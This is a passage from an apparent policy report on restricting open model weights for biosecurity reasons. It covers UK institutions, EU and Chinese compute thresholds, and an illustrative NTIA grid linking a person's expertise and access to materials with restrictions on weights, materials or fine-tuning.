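The United Kingdom seems to have no law written to stop a release of model weights. Its AI Security Institute tests open models, and in November the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab would be well suited to comparing test results with reports from DNA companies, though it could only advise ministers on how to respond.

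### Has any government set a threshold?

No government appears to have published a threshold for restricting weights that is based on purchase records. The EU and Chinese criteria describe the model rather than how people have used it. The EU's figure is 10^25 operations used in training, while China's draft uses 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

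The nearest thing to a rule for this decision is a sample grid in NTIA's *Appendix*, which the agency offered only as an illustration. The grid considers both the minimum training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. In the table, "weights" means limits on open weights and on access to closed models, "materials" means limits on the materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customising closed models.

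| Where the materials come from | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
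| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The grid partly supports both sides of the argument about checkpoints. If a model helps only people with at least a master's degree, heavy regulation of suppliers removes the reason to limit weights. But if it helps an average person, limiting weights is the only option left once the government has regulated suppliers as heavily as it can.

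Purchase tracking appears in the template only as an example of light regulation. NTIA expected officials to fill in the grid by having experts test models, and it didn't mention using the tracking records. A file on Dale would show how much biology he had studied before he placed his order, so it could still help officials choose the column.
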